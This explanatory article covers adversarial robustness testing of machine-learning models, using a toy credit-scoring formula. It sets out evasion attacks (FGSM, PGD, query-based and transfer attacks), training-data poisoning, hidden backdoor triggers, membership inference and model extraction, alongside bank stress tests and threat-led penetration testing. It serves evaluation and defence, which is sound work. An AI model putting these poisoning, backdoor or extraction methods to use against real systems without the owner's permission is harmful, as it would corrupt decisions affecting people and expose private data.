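# Testing Machine-Learning Models for Robustness and Explainability under Simulated Attack

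## What is being tested, and what does resilience testing contribute?

Testing a machine-learning model under simulated attack means trying, with the owner's permission, to make the model fail before a real attacker or an ordinary accident does. Testers alter the model's inputs, its training data or the software around it, and record how often the outputs go wrong. Some also check the explanation that comes with an output. They test whether it matches what the model relies on (faithfulness) and whether it stays much the same when the input changes slightly (stability). Much of the method comes from machine-learning research, and part comes from older practices in banking and in running large computer systems, where testers examine a whole organisation or service.

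### Models, predictions and gradients

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose adjustable numbers are set by a computer working through example data. The function takes a list of numbers, called features, that describe a case, and returns an output. Engineers call that output a prediction even when it isn't about the future, as when a model labels a photograph.

A lender's credit-scoring model can be as small as one line:

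score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 1 × tenure − 0.8

Tenure is the time an applicant has spent in the current job. The lender rescales all three features to between 0 and 1 and approves applicants who score above zero. An applicant with income 0.6, debt 0.2 and tenure 0.5, written (0.6, 0.2, 0.5), scores 1.2 − 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.3 and gets the loan.

A model's gradient lists how fast its output changes as each feature changes while the others stay fixed. For the credit model it is (2, −3, 1). If the applicant's debt rises by 0.1, the score falls by 0.3 to exactly zero and the lender refuses; a fall of 0.1 in income would have lowered it by only 0.2. In a neural network, which chains together many layers of simple arithmetic, the gradient differs from one input to the next, so a tester has to compute it for each case. The gradient shows which small change moves the output most, which is useful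 both to an attacker and to someone trying to explain a decision.

### Robustness and resilience

Robustness is how far a model's outputs stay correct when something disturbs its inputs, training data or surroundings, by accident or on purpose. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, make this testable by requiring the tester to state which input changes count and how much loss of performance is tolerable. A model is then robust if no change in that range reduces its performance by more than the tolerable amount, which is far smaller for a model that supports clinical decisions than for a spam filter. Their definition concerns input data, but their list of threats also includes poisoned training data, which an attacker has tampered with before the model learns from it.

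High accuracy in ordinary testing does not show that a model is robust. Developers usually measure accuracy on examples held back from the data set used for training, so the test closely resembles the training data. Ben Braiek and Khomh treat high accuracy on such a test as necessary but not sufficient. One simple measure of robustness they give is accuracy on disturbed data divided by accuracy on clean data. A model that is right 90% of the time on clean data and 72% on disturbed data scores 0.8. The ratio should be read alongside the two accuracies, because a model with accuracies of 60% and 57% scores 0.95 but is less accurate on both kinds of data.

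Snow on a traffic sign is a natural disturbance. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. Ben Braiek and Khomh mention noise, imperceptible to a human viewer, that leads a model to label moles in medical images as malignant. Testers should measure the two kinds of risk differently. Snow falls on signs more or less at random, so the model's average performance over many snowy signs describes the risk fairly well. An average is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker, who looks for the worst case.

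Resilience is broader than robustness because it covers the ability of a whole system to keep working through a disturbance, notice it and recover. If an applicant submits a forged payslip and the credit model approves the loan, the model has failed, but the lender has still coped if a clerk then calls the employer, stops the payment and corrects the record. A lender can also have a very robust model and be unable to use it because its only server is down.

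### Explanations and feature attribution

Explainability is the extent to which people can find out how a model produces its outputs. Anyone can read the weights in the credit formula, but people can't understand a large neural network just by reading it, so researchers construct explanations afterwards from its inputs, internal values and outputs.

A feature attribution explains one prediction by giving each feature a number for its contribution. A contribution only makes sense relative to a baseline. Here the baseline is an average applicant at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), who scores −0.8 and whom the lender refuses. The applicant above scores 0.3, which is 1.1 higher. Because the model is a weighted sum, each feature's share of that 1.1 is its weight times the difference in that feature's value between the two applicants.

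| Feature | Applicant | Average applicant | Weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Debt | 0.2 | 0.5 | −3 | 0.9 |
| Tenure | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Low debt accounts for most of the gap. Tenure contributes zero because this applicant's tenure is average, even though the model gives tenure a weight of 1. The explanation changes if the applicant is instead compared with a better-paid one at (0.8, 0.2, 0.5), who scores 0.7. Income then contributes −0.4 and debt contributes nothing. Both explanations are correct, so a tester has to keep the comparison fixed, or the explanation will look unstable even though the model has not changed.

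There is no single obvious way to divide a neural network's prediction among its inputs. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, run the model on altered inputs and work out each input's contribution from the outputs. For images, a saliency map colours each pixel by its influence on the result. Ben Braiek and Khomh regard such explanations as a way to check robustness alongside accuracy, since if the explanations for new inputs look unlike those for familiar ones, the model may be misbehaving because the data have shifted. An attacker can also use a saliency map to aim noise at the regions that matter most.

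### Bank stress tests

A stress test examines something under chosen bad conditions, with or without an attacker. A bank stress test has no attacker. It calculates how banks would fare in a recession, without touching their computers. The Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, writes a scenario, collects data from each bank on its finances and risks, and runs both through its own models to project losses, revenue and capital. The figure that gets the most attention is the common equity tier 1 ratio, which compares a bank's highest-quality capital, mostly shareholders' money, with its assets weighted for risk.

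In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rose to 10%, house prices fell by 30%, commercial property prices by 39% and share prices by 58%. The Federal Reserve (2026) projected that 32 banks would lose nearly $708 billion in total. It projected that their combined capital ratio would fall from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%, then recover to 12.7% by early 2028. Every bank stayed above the regulatory minimum of 4.5% in the projections.

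According to the Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), each large bank must also hold a buffer of at least 2.5% on top of that minimum. The buffer's size depends partly on the bank's stress test result, so a bad result normally makes a bank hold more capital. The 2026 results will not have this effect because the Federal Reserve has kept the existing buffers until 2027 while it reviews public comments on the models that produce the results.

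A result of this kind applies to little beyond the scenario tested. In the American scenario, short-term interest rates fell almost to zero, while in the Bank of England's *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2025), gas prices rose 300% and the central bank's own rate reached 8%. Surviving the first scenario does not show that a bank would survive the second. Even small changes to a scenario can affect the results. Long-term rates fell less in the 2026 American test than in the 2025 test, and the Federal Reserve counts the higher rates among the reasons projected interest income improved.

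### Threat-led penetration testing

In a penetration test, specialists break into a computer system with its owner's permission. In the threat-led version, they imitate the attackers that a particular firm is likely to face. British regulators have run a threat-led scheme for financial firms, called CBEST, since 2014. A CBEST assessment usually takes nine to twelve months, and the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* divides it into four phases.

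1. Initiation, about six weeks. The regulator picks out the services whose disruption would harm customers or the financial system. A small control group inside the firm lists the systems behind each service, and the two sides agree what the testers will try to do to them: expose data, corrupt it or make it unavailable. The firm then hires two accredited companies, one for intelligence and one for the attack.
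2. Threat intelligence, about ten weeks. The intelligence company studies the firm from outside, as a criminal would, looking for leaked information and exposed machines. It profiles the groups most likely to strike and writes scenarios based on real attacks, keeping to the probable and leaving aside the merely possible. It has to consider dishonest employees and compromised suppliers too.
3. Penetration testing, about fourteen weeks. The testers attack the live systems. Only the control group knows, so the security staff react as they would to a real intrusion. The testers then assess how well those staff detected and answered the attack, and give an opinion on how much further they could have got with more time.
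4. Closure, about four weeks. The firm writes a repair plan, and the regulator follows its progress, commonly for another six to twelve months.

The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) follows much the same sequence and adds some precision. Each system in scope has at least one "flag", a concrete objective for the attackers to reach. The test includes at least three scenarios, which together must threaten the availability, integrity and confidentiality of the firm's systems and data. One of the three may use techniques that nobody has yet seen in real attacks. The active attack lasts at least twelve weeks. If the attackers get stuck, the firm can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that strong outer defences don't leave the systems behind them untested. The testers log any leg-up they receive.

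Afterwards, the attackers write a report and the defenders write another, matching their log entries to each step of the attack. Both teams then go through the whole sequence together. This gives the firm a record of which steps its staff noticed and which they missed. TIBER-EU is guidance; the binding requirements are in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act and its technical standards (ECB, 2025).

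Neither scheme has a pass mark. This seems right, because the outcome depends heavily on one team's skill and how many weeks it had. A firm that kept its flags safe for twelve weeks might have lost them if the test had run longer.

### Fault injection

Engineers who run large computer services test them more crudely, by deliberately switching off a server, delaying messages or cutting a connection and checking whether the rest of the service keeps working. Netflix popularized one form of this fault injection, called chaos engineering, with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen servers in the live service.

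A careful experiment begins with a measure of normal operation, such as the number of orders customers complete each minute. The engineers predict that this number will stay within a certain range when a given fault occurs. They inject the fault into a small share of the traffic so they can stop quickly, and compare that share with the rest. If the prediction fails, they repair the weakness and run the experiment again.

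Suppose the lender gets its debt figures from an outside credit agency, and an engineer cuts the connection. If the lender's software replaces the missing figure with zero, the average applicant's score rises from −0.8 to 0.7 and the loan is approved. The formula still calculates correctly, so a test that used only valid figures would miss the problem. A resilience test would examine how long the fault goes unnoticed, whether the software sends incomplete applications to a human, and what the lender does about the loans it has approved in the meantime.

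### What carries over to a model test

CBEST begins by identifying what to protect, and a model test can do the same. For the lender, this is the approval decision. An attack that moves an applicant's score from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing that decision does not matter here, although a general measure of error would count it.

The intelligence phase then adds an attacker with a motive and limited means. In security research, a threat model states what an attacker is assumed to want, know and be able to change. The lender's threat model might describe an applicant who wants a loan and knows that debt counts against applicants, but has never seen the formula. This applicant could understate debt but not overstate tenure, because the employer confirms it. An attack from inside the lender would need a different threat model and probably a different test.

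Bank stress tests contribute the practice of setting limits in advance. A model test needs one limit on the severity of the attack and another on the damage the owner will accept. The first is the perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the simulated attacker may make to an input. Suppose ε is 0.1 for debt, and the lender will tolerate wrongly approving 2 in every 100 applicants it ought to refuse. An applicant whose true figures are (0.6, 0.35, 0.5) scores −0.15. By declaring a debt of 0.25, the same applicant scores 0.15 and gets the loan, and the tester counts one success for the attack. A tester who chose ε after seeing the results could easily find a value at which the model happens to pass. Choosing ε beforehand does not guarantee that it is the right value, just as the next recession may not match the published scenario.

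Recovery is the easiest part for model testers to leave out. The bank figures include the rise back to 12.7%, and TIBER-EU compares what the defenders noticed with what the attackers did. Testing recovery in the lender's case means finding out whether a later check against the credit file exposes the false debt figure, how many loans the lender has made by then, and whether the bad records stay in the training data for the model's next version.

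The analogy fails on scope, because CBEST and TIBER-EU test an organisation, including its staff and procedures, whereas most model tests examine one component. The ECB similarly distinguishes ordinary penetration tests, which find technical weaknesses, often in a single system in isolation, from tests that reproduce a targeted attack on a whole institution. A typical model test is closer to an ordinary penetration test, and it involves no defenders whose reaction times could be measured. A failure may therefore exaggerate the danger if a clerk would have caught the forged payslip. Passing the test may also give false comfort, because an intruder who can change "refused" to "approved" in the lender's database does not need an adversarial example.

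Testing a component has the large advantage that it can be repeated. Testers can attack a copy of the credit model a million times without risk to customers, and report a failure rate. The ECB expects an institution to go through a TIBER-EU test about once every three years, because of the cost. A handful of scenarios at that interval gives a detailed account of a few attacks, but is too small a sample for a useful failure rate.

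## How are attacks and bad conditions simulated?

To simulate an attack, testers start from a threat model, pick a method that exploits the attacker's assumed powers as fully as possible, and run it on many inputs. For a stress test without an attacker, they start from a condition that worries the model's owner, such as blurred photographs or a recession.

### Threat models

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, sort attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued their taxonomy as voluntary guidance. An attacker may want to stop other people from using the system (availability), make it produce outputs that suit the attacker (integrity), or learn something confidential about the model or its training data (privacy). These three goals are close to the ones in TIBER-EU.

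Attackers' capabilities vary widely. Some attackers can control part of the training data, the model's parameters or the source code of the training software, while others can only alter inputs once the model is in use, or send queries and read the answers. The taxonomy also separates attackers who can choose the labels on training examples (the answers the model should learn) from those who can only supply the examples.

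In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters and training data. Few loan applicants will ever see a lender's model, but a white-box test shows how much harm an attack could do if an employee leaked it. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's workings but may be able to query it. Grey-box attacks lie between the two. An adaptive attacker also knows which defences the owner has added and designs the attack around them.

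### Attacks on training, inputs and secrets

Evasion attacks alter the input to a trained model, either digitally or physically. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed spectacle frames that fooled face recognition and stickers that made a classifier misread road signs. Real attackers often use cruder methods. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, an American identity-checking service, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Vassilev and colleagues also report that researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimization.

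Poisoning attacks alter what the model learns. Suppose the lender keeps its three weights but resets the constant every year. It calculates 2 × income − 3 × debt + tenure for each past borrower and sets the cut-off halfway between the average for those who repaid and the average for those who defaulted. With 90 borrowers in each group and averages of 1.2 and 0.4, the cut-off is 0.8, so the formula's constant is −0.8. An attacker then adds ten false borrowers, each with income 0.1, debt 0.8 and tenure 0.2, for a total of −2.0, and marks them as having repaid. The average for the repaid group falls to 0.88 and the cut-off to 0.64. Every applicant's score rises by 0.16, so the applicant at −0.15 gets the loan without falsifying any figures.

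Ten such odd records would stand out, and one common defence is to remove outliers before training. This works less well when the attacker spreads the effect over more records that each look ordinary. Poisoning is harder to carry out than evasion because the attacker needs a way into the training process, but a model that keeps learning from its users provides one. Spammers, for example, sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to mistrain its spam filter.

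A backdoor is a form of poisoning that stays hidden until the attacker uses it. The attacker adds a small pattern, such as a patch in the corner, to some training images and gives them all the same false label. The model learns to associate the pattern with that label but otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary accuracy tests won't reveal the backdoor. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later inputs. The three-weight credit formula is too simple to contain this kind of backdoor, but a neural network could learn to approve anyone whose tenure is exactly 0.377.

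Privacy attacks use a model's outputs to learn private information about its training data, rather than trying to change those outputs. In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Models usually make smaller errors on examples they trained on, so a simple method is to guess that a record was included if the model's error on it is below some threshold. Other attacks reconstruct training records or estimate facts about the whole data set, such as the share of people with a sensitive characteristic.

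In model extraction, an attacker copies the model. If the lender's website displays scores, an attacker can do this by submitting just four invented applicants. The scores for (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are −0.8, 1.2, −3.8 and 0.2. Subtracting the first score from each of the others gives the weights 2, −3 and 1. A large neural network is much harder to copy, so attackers generally settle for a substitute that performs similarly. Extraction is often a step towards evasion, since an attacker who knows the formula can plan a white-box attack.

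### The fast gradient sign method

Most evasion algorithms adjust a model's input to increase its loss, a number that is large when the model is confidently wrong. Training reduces the loss by adjusting the model's parameters, which the attacker leaves unchanged.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here x is the original input, y is the correct answer, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so the attacker moves every feature by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss. Researchers call a limit that applies to each feature separately an ℓ∞ ("L-infinity") budget.

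The applicant at (0.6, 0.2, 0.5) deserves a loan and scores 0.3. The attacker wants the lender to refuse, perhaps to steer a good customer to a rival, and can tamper with the figures before they reach the model. The gradient of the score is (2, −3, 1), so the attacker lowers income, raises debt and lowers tenure, each by ε = 0.06. This changes the figures to (0.54, 0.26, 0.44) and the score to 1.08 − 0.78 + 0.44 − 0.8 = −0.06, so the lender refuses.

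No other change within the budget could lower the score further. Moving income by ε changes the score by 2ε, debt by 3ε and tenure by ε, so the attacker can lower the score by at most 6ε. A budget of 0.05 brings the score to exactly zero, which counts as a refusal. FGSM therefore finds the true worst case for a weighted sum, and the calculation also proves that no change within a budget below 0.05 can get this applicant refused.

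The result depends on the threat model as well as on ε. If the employer confirms tenure and pay, the attacker can change only debt and can shift the model's output half as far.

| What the attacker can change | Largest change in score | Smallest ε that causes refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Income, debt and tenure | 6ε | 0.05 |
| Income and debt | 5ε | 0.06 |
| Debt only | 3ε | 0.10 |

Such restrictions matter most for data that describe people, software or network traffic. Almost any small change to a pixel gives another valid image. Vassilev and colleagues note that in security applications, methods developed for images often produce examples that could not exist, such as a program that no longer runs.

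### Why random noise is a poor substitute

Testing with random noise instead of the gradient can miss a model's weakness to attack. At ε = 0.06, the gradient attack always causes this applicant to be refused, but noise drawn uniformly between −0.06 and 0.06 for each feature does so only about once in 288 draws.

The figure comes from comparing two volumes. Let a, b and c be the amounts by which the noise in income, debt and tenure falls short of the attacker's choice. Each lies between 0 and 0.12, so all possible combinations fill a cube with sides of 0.12. The score after the noise is −0.06 + 2a + 3b + c, so the lender refuses only when 2a + 3b + c is at most 0.06. The combinations that lead to refusal fill a pyramid in one corner of the cube. Its edges along the three axes are 0.03, 0.02 and 0.06, so its volume is 0.03 × 0.02 × 0.06 ÷ 6 = 0.000006. The cube's volume is 0.001728, which is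 288 times as large.

A tester who ran 100 draws would have about a 71% chance of seeing no failure. Close to the threshold, the noise test is almost useless. At ε = 0.055, random noise causes a refusal about once in 1,775 draws, while the attack succeeds every time. At ε = 0.1, noise causes a refusal in about 9% of draws. That rate could never pass 50%, however large the budget, because random noise raises the score as often as it lowers it.

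The difference grows with the number of features. In a weighted sum of n features whose weights are all the same size, w, the attacker moves the score by nwε because all the small changes push in the same direction. Under uniform noise, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical movement (one standard deviation) is only wε√(n/3). The attack is therefore √(3n) times as strong. That ratio is 3 for three features and 96 for a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which contains 3,072 numbers. No practical number of random draws would produce a movement of 96 standard deviations. Over small distances, neural networks often behave enough like weighted sums for the same cancellation to occur.

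Noise tests are still useful for estimating how often accidental errors of a given size will change a decision, which may be a more pressing risk than an attack for a lender with sloppy records. They are almost no help in estimating the risk from someone who chooses the errors.

### Projected gradient descent and other white-box methods

In a neural network, the gradient changes along the way, so one large step can miss. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a network that refuses the applicant for debts between 0.22 and 0.25 but, through some quirk of training, approves again above 0.25. An attacker who uses FGSM with a budget of 0.06 jumps from a debt of 0.20 to 0.26 and skips the range where the network refuses.

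Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps:

1. Start at the original input, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point and move every feature by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If any feature is now more than ε from its original value, or outside its valid range, move it back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
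4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, and then, if the computing budget allows, start again from other random points. The attack succeeds if any of these runs finds an input that the model gets wrong.

Steps 2 and 3 together are xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y))), where Π is the projection. With α = 0.01, the attacker reaches a debt of 0.23 on the third step and finds the refusal that FGSM missed. On the original formula, PGD finds nothing that FGSM missed. With α = 0.02, it reaches (0.54, 0.26, 0.44) there after three steps, and the projection cancels every further step.

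On real networks, the choice of attack considerably changes the result. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports 86.36% accuracy without an attack for a defended image classifier. Under attacks with the same budget, its accuracy was 60.44% for FGSM, 52.70% for PGD with 20 steps, and below 50% for AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the model's robustness by more than ten percentage points.

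Some white-box methods look for the smallest change that works instead of searching within a fixed budget. DeepFool treats the network as a weighted sum near the current input, moves to where that sum predicts a change of decision, and repeats. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimizes both the size of the change and a measure of the model's success. These methods often measure a change by its ℓ2 length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each feature. For the credit applicant, the shortest change that causes refusal has length 0.3 ÷ √14, or about 0.080.

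In *Testing the limits*, Zarras et al. (2025) ran FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner against five neural networks. The simpler networks sometimes resisted the attacks better than the complex ones, and they recommend choosing the attack and its settings to suit the network. They also warn that if the system resizes or rescales inputs before they reach the model, the tester must reproduce those steps exactly, or the gradients will be wrong and the attack will look weaker than it is.

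### Attacks without the gradient

An attacker who can see scores but not the formula can estimate the gradient from queries. Raising the applicant's income from 0.60 to 0.61 lifts the score from 0.30 to 0.32, so the slope for income is 0.02 ÷ 0.01 = 2. Two more queries give the slopes for debt and tenure, and the attacker can then proceed as in FGSM. Testing one number at a time would take 3,072 extra queries for each gradient of a small colour image, so practical attacks use estimates that need fewer queries. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier.

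If the lender reveals only "approved" or "refused", the attacker can start from an application that the lender refuses, such as the average applicant's at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and move towards the target applicant. Along the straight line between them, the decision changes at about (0.573, 0.282, 0.5). The attacker can find that point by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it, and seven queries narrow it to less than 1% of the line. The largest change from the target applicant is then 0.082, in debt. The attacker next tries small sideways moves along the boundary and keeps those that bring the application closer to the target. With enough queries, this reduces the largest change towards the true minimum of 0.05.

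A transfer attack may need no queries to the real model. The attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, attacks the substitute, and submits the resulting input to the real model. Suppose the substitute's weights are 1, −1 and 0.5. These all differ from the real weights but have the same signs. FGSM uses only the signs, so the attack works exactly as well as it would with the real formula. If the substitute has the wrong sign for tenure, the attacker raises tenure instead of lowering it. The score then moves by 2ε + 3ε − ε = 4ε, which is 0.24 at ε = 0.06, and the lender still approves the loan.

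### Why AutoAttack combines several methods

An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the attack does not suit the model. If the lender rounds all three features to one decimal place before scoring them, tiny changes have no effect on the score. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so FGSM and PGD give the tester no direction to move in. But the rounded model is easier to fool. The attacked figures (0.54, 0.26, 0.44) round to (0.5, 0.3, 0.4), which score −0.3, compared with −0.06 without rounding. Even random noise at ε = 0.06 now succeeds about once in 13 draws. Researchers call this loss of useful gradients gradient masking, and several published defences relied on it and later failed.

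AutoAttack guards against such mistakes by running four attacks with fixed settings. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the attacks and attributes the test's popularity to earlier advice to use varied attacks and check that each has run long enough.

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Cross-entropy is the usual training loss, and it grows as the model gives the correct class a lower probability.
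- Targeted Auto-PGD aims at particular wrong classes and uses a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. This compares gaps between the model's raw scores, so a model cannot blunt the attack just by multiplying all its scores by a large number.
- The targeted Fast Adaptive Boundary attack searches for the smallest change that crosses into another class.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help, so it can still work on a model with masked gradients.

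An image counts as correctly classified only if the model gets it right under all four attacks. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 clean images correctly. The gradient attacks cause it to misclassify 30 of those 90, and Square Attack causes it to misclassify 20, including 5 that the gradient attacks missed. The model's robust accuracy is then 55%, compared with 60% under the gradient attacks alone and 70% under Square Attack alone.

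The extra attacks may break no additional images on a model without masked gradients. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), for example, the boundary and square attacks broke no images beyond those that the two versions of Auto-PGD had already broken. This is useful evidence against masking, since a large gap would have suggested it. But AutoAttack is a fixed procedure, so testers still need an adaptive attack for a defence that its four methods do not suit.

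### Measuring the damage

Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal. The two do not always add up to 100%, because testers usually attack only the inputs that the model classified correctly to begin with. If a model classifies 90 of 100 inputs correctly before the attack and 60 after it, its robust accuracy is 60%, but the attack success rate is 30 out of 90, or 33%. The success rate would probably be lower if the attacker had to produce one particular wrong answer, so testers need to report both the attacker's goal and which inputs they counted.

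Both measures depend on ε, and a single value can mislead. A security evaluation curve plots performance against the strength of the attack. Four applicants have appeared so far, with scores of 0.3, 0.7, −0.15 and −0.8. If the lender's decision on each is correct, and an attacker can change all three features, the curve looks like this:

| ε | Applicants whose decision the attack reverses | Robust accuracy |
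|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 100% |
| 0.03 | −0.15 | 75% |
| 0.06 | −0.15, 0.3 | 50% |
| 0.12 | −0.15, 0.3, 0.7 | 25% |
| 0.14 | All four | 0% |

The shape of the curve of accuracy against attack budget shows whether a model fails gradually or all at once. Any model should fail if the budget is large enough, because the attacker could then replace the input altogether, so a curve that levels off well above zero suggests the attack is not working properly.

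*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) contains a comparable series of results for an image classifier with 100 classes. When training used ten-step PGD, accuracy under AutoAttack was 23.78% at a budget of 8/255, 15.61% at 12/255, 10.93% at 16/255 and 4.13% at 32/255. A single-step training method that needs less computation gave almost the same results at the three smaller budgets but 0.00% at the largest. Such a series is a security evaluation curve only if the developers test one trained model at every budget; if they retrain for each budget, it compares training methods.

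### Results on image benchmarks

The best-known public record of robust accuracy is *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), a leaderboard for image classifiers. It tests every entry with AutoAttack, restricts which kinds of model can enter, and invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack seems to have overestimated a model's robustness.

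The leaderboard uses three collections of photographs: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have small images in 10 and 100 classes respectively, and ImageNet, which has larger images in 1,000 classes. Computers store the brightness of each colour in a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each number by up to 8. The ℓ2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each number by only about 2.3, but the attacker may also concentrate it in a few places.

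*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 defended models on the leaderboard with ordinary models. The leading entries all use MeanSparse, a method from 2024.

| Images and budget | Defended models | Average robust accuracy | Best robust accuracy | Same model without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 53.44% | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 76.36% | 87.28% | 95.51% |
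| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 32.12% | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 46.69% | 62.12% | 78.80% |

Progress on the first row has been slow. The RobustBench leaderboard of late 2020 lists an undefended network that classified 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but none after the attack. An influential defended model from 2018 reached 44.04% accuracy under attack, and the best model on that leaderboard reached 65.87%. The current leader still gets about a quarter of attacked images wrong, although changes this small would hardly bother a human viewer.

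Most of these defences rely on adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model their correct labels. This usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Bunzel found that defended models in the first row were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate on clean images than undefended models of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-100, the average loss was 17.47 points. These averages are approximate because about half of the comparisons used a similar design when there was no figure for the exact one.

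Small differences between published figures mean little. AutoAttack takes a lot of computation, so some researchers test fewer images. With 1,024 images, the number used in *Reducing information dependency*, chance alone gives a margin of about 3 points either way when accuracy is near 50%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes a test that used a quarter of the images, along with other shortcuts, and gave accuracies about half a point above the leaderboard's. It also ranks a different network first on CIFAR-10. The table shows the leaderboard as of mid-2026, but the newest model in Bunzel's list dates from 2024, so the table may miss stronger models that nobody has submitted.

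A good result under one budget does not guarantee a good result under another kind of change. *Auto-ART* (2026), which presents an automated testing tool, reports that the worst-case gap between types of budget averaged 23.5 percentage points across ten leaderboard models. The figures also do not cover fog, bad lighting or a new camera, which require a different kind of test.

### Stress tests without an attacker

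Engineers test a model on corrupted inputs by applying the kinds of damage they expect in use. They might blur, darken or compress a set of images at several levels of severity and record the accuracy at each level. For the lender's model, they might delete fields, substitute out-of-date debt figures or put incomes in the wrong column. As with snow on traffic signs, average accuracy is a sensible summary if the mix of faults in the test resembles the mix in use.

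*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) describes several designs for stress tests. One divides the test data by a characteristic, such as age, and compares performance between the groups. A shifted evaluation uses data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as corrupted images or patients from another hospital, and some reporting standards for medical AI require it. A contrastive evaluation changes one thing about an input and checks how the output responds. For example, a lender could submit the same application under two different first names and check that the decision stays the same.

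Population shifts take more care to test than corruption because the correct answer may change too. Suppose a recession lowers the applicant's income by 0.1 and raises debt by 0.05. The score drops from 0.3 to −0.05, and the lender refuses. The refusal in the FGSM example was a mistake because the applicant's real finances had not changed. Here they have changed, so the refusal may be right. To find out, the lender needs records of how often similar borrowers repaid in an earlier recession. Without them, the tester can tell that the model's decisions would change, but not whether they would get worse.

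### Underspecification

Two models can perform equally well in ordinary testing but behave differently under stress. D'Amour and colleagues attribute this to underspecification, meaning that the training data and procedure do not determine which of many equally accurate models the developer gets. Neural networks usually start training from random numbers, so running the same procedure twice produces two different models.

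The credit formula can show how this happens. Suppose that in the lender's records income and tenure always have the same value, because all its past customers worked for firms that raised pay with length of service. Two formulas then fit the records equally well:

Model A: score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 1 × tenure − 0.8

Model B: score = 3 × income − 3 × debt − 0.8

The two models give identical scores for every past customer, so no test on held-out records could separate them. Suppose the lender then opens a branch near a new technology company and receives an application from a well-paid recent recruit at (0.7, 0.3, 0.1). Model A scores the applicant −0.2 and refuses, while Model B gives 0.4 and approves. A stress test on applicants with high pay and short tenure would expose this disagreement, but the old records cannot show which model is right. To decide, the lender needs new data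 or a reason to believe that tenure matters in its own right.

This affects how developers choose between models. They usually train several and keep the one with the highest accuracy on held-out data, but *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) warns that such accuracy is not a reliable guide to performance on different data. The researchers trained sets of models that had similar accuracy on familiar data but behaved differently elsewhere. They measure how underspecified a task is by counting the distinct models they can find. They do not treat the diagnosis as pass or fail, since all but the simplest tasks are underspecified to some extent. They add that a model may also do well on a stress test by accident. Even if Model B suits the recruits at the new company, it may do badly on applicants who differ from past customers in some other way.

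*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) reports that researchers have since used stress tests for underspecification in medical imaging, clinical prediction and language tasks. It also mentions a method by Hinns and colleagues that compares feature attributions from models trained in the same way. This comparison would reveal the difference between the lender's models before the first recruit applied. A past customer at (0.8, 0.2, 0.8) scores 1.8 higher than the average applicant under both models, but 0.6 of that is attributed to income and 0.3 to tenure in Model A, compared with 0.9 to income and nothing to tenure in Model B.

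## How is an explanation tested?

Comparing two models' attributions, as in the last example, is only useful if the attributions are right, so testers check them for faithfulness and stability. They can check an explanation of the credit formula by reading its weights, but for a large neural network they have to alter the input, the model or the training data and see whether the results fit the explanation.

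### Why a plausible explanation may be wrong

Researchers often judge a new explanation method by looking at a few examples. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu et al., 2025) cites a survey of about 300 papers that proposed such methods. One in three relied entirely on anecdotes, and only one in seven included a user study.

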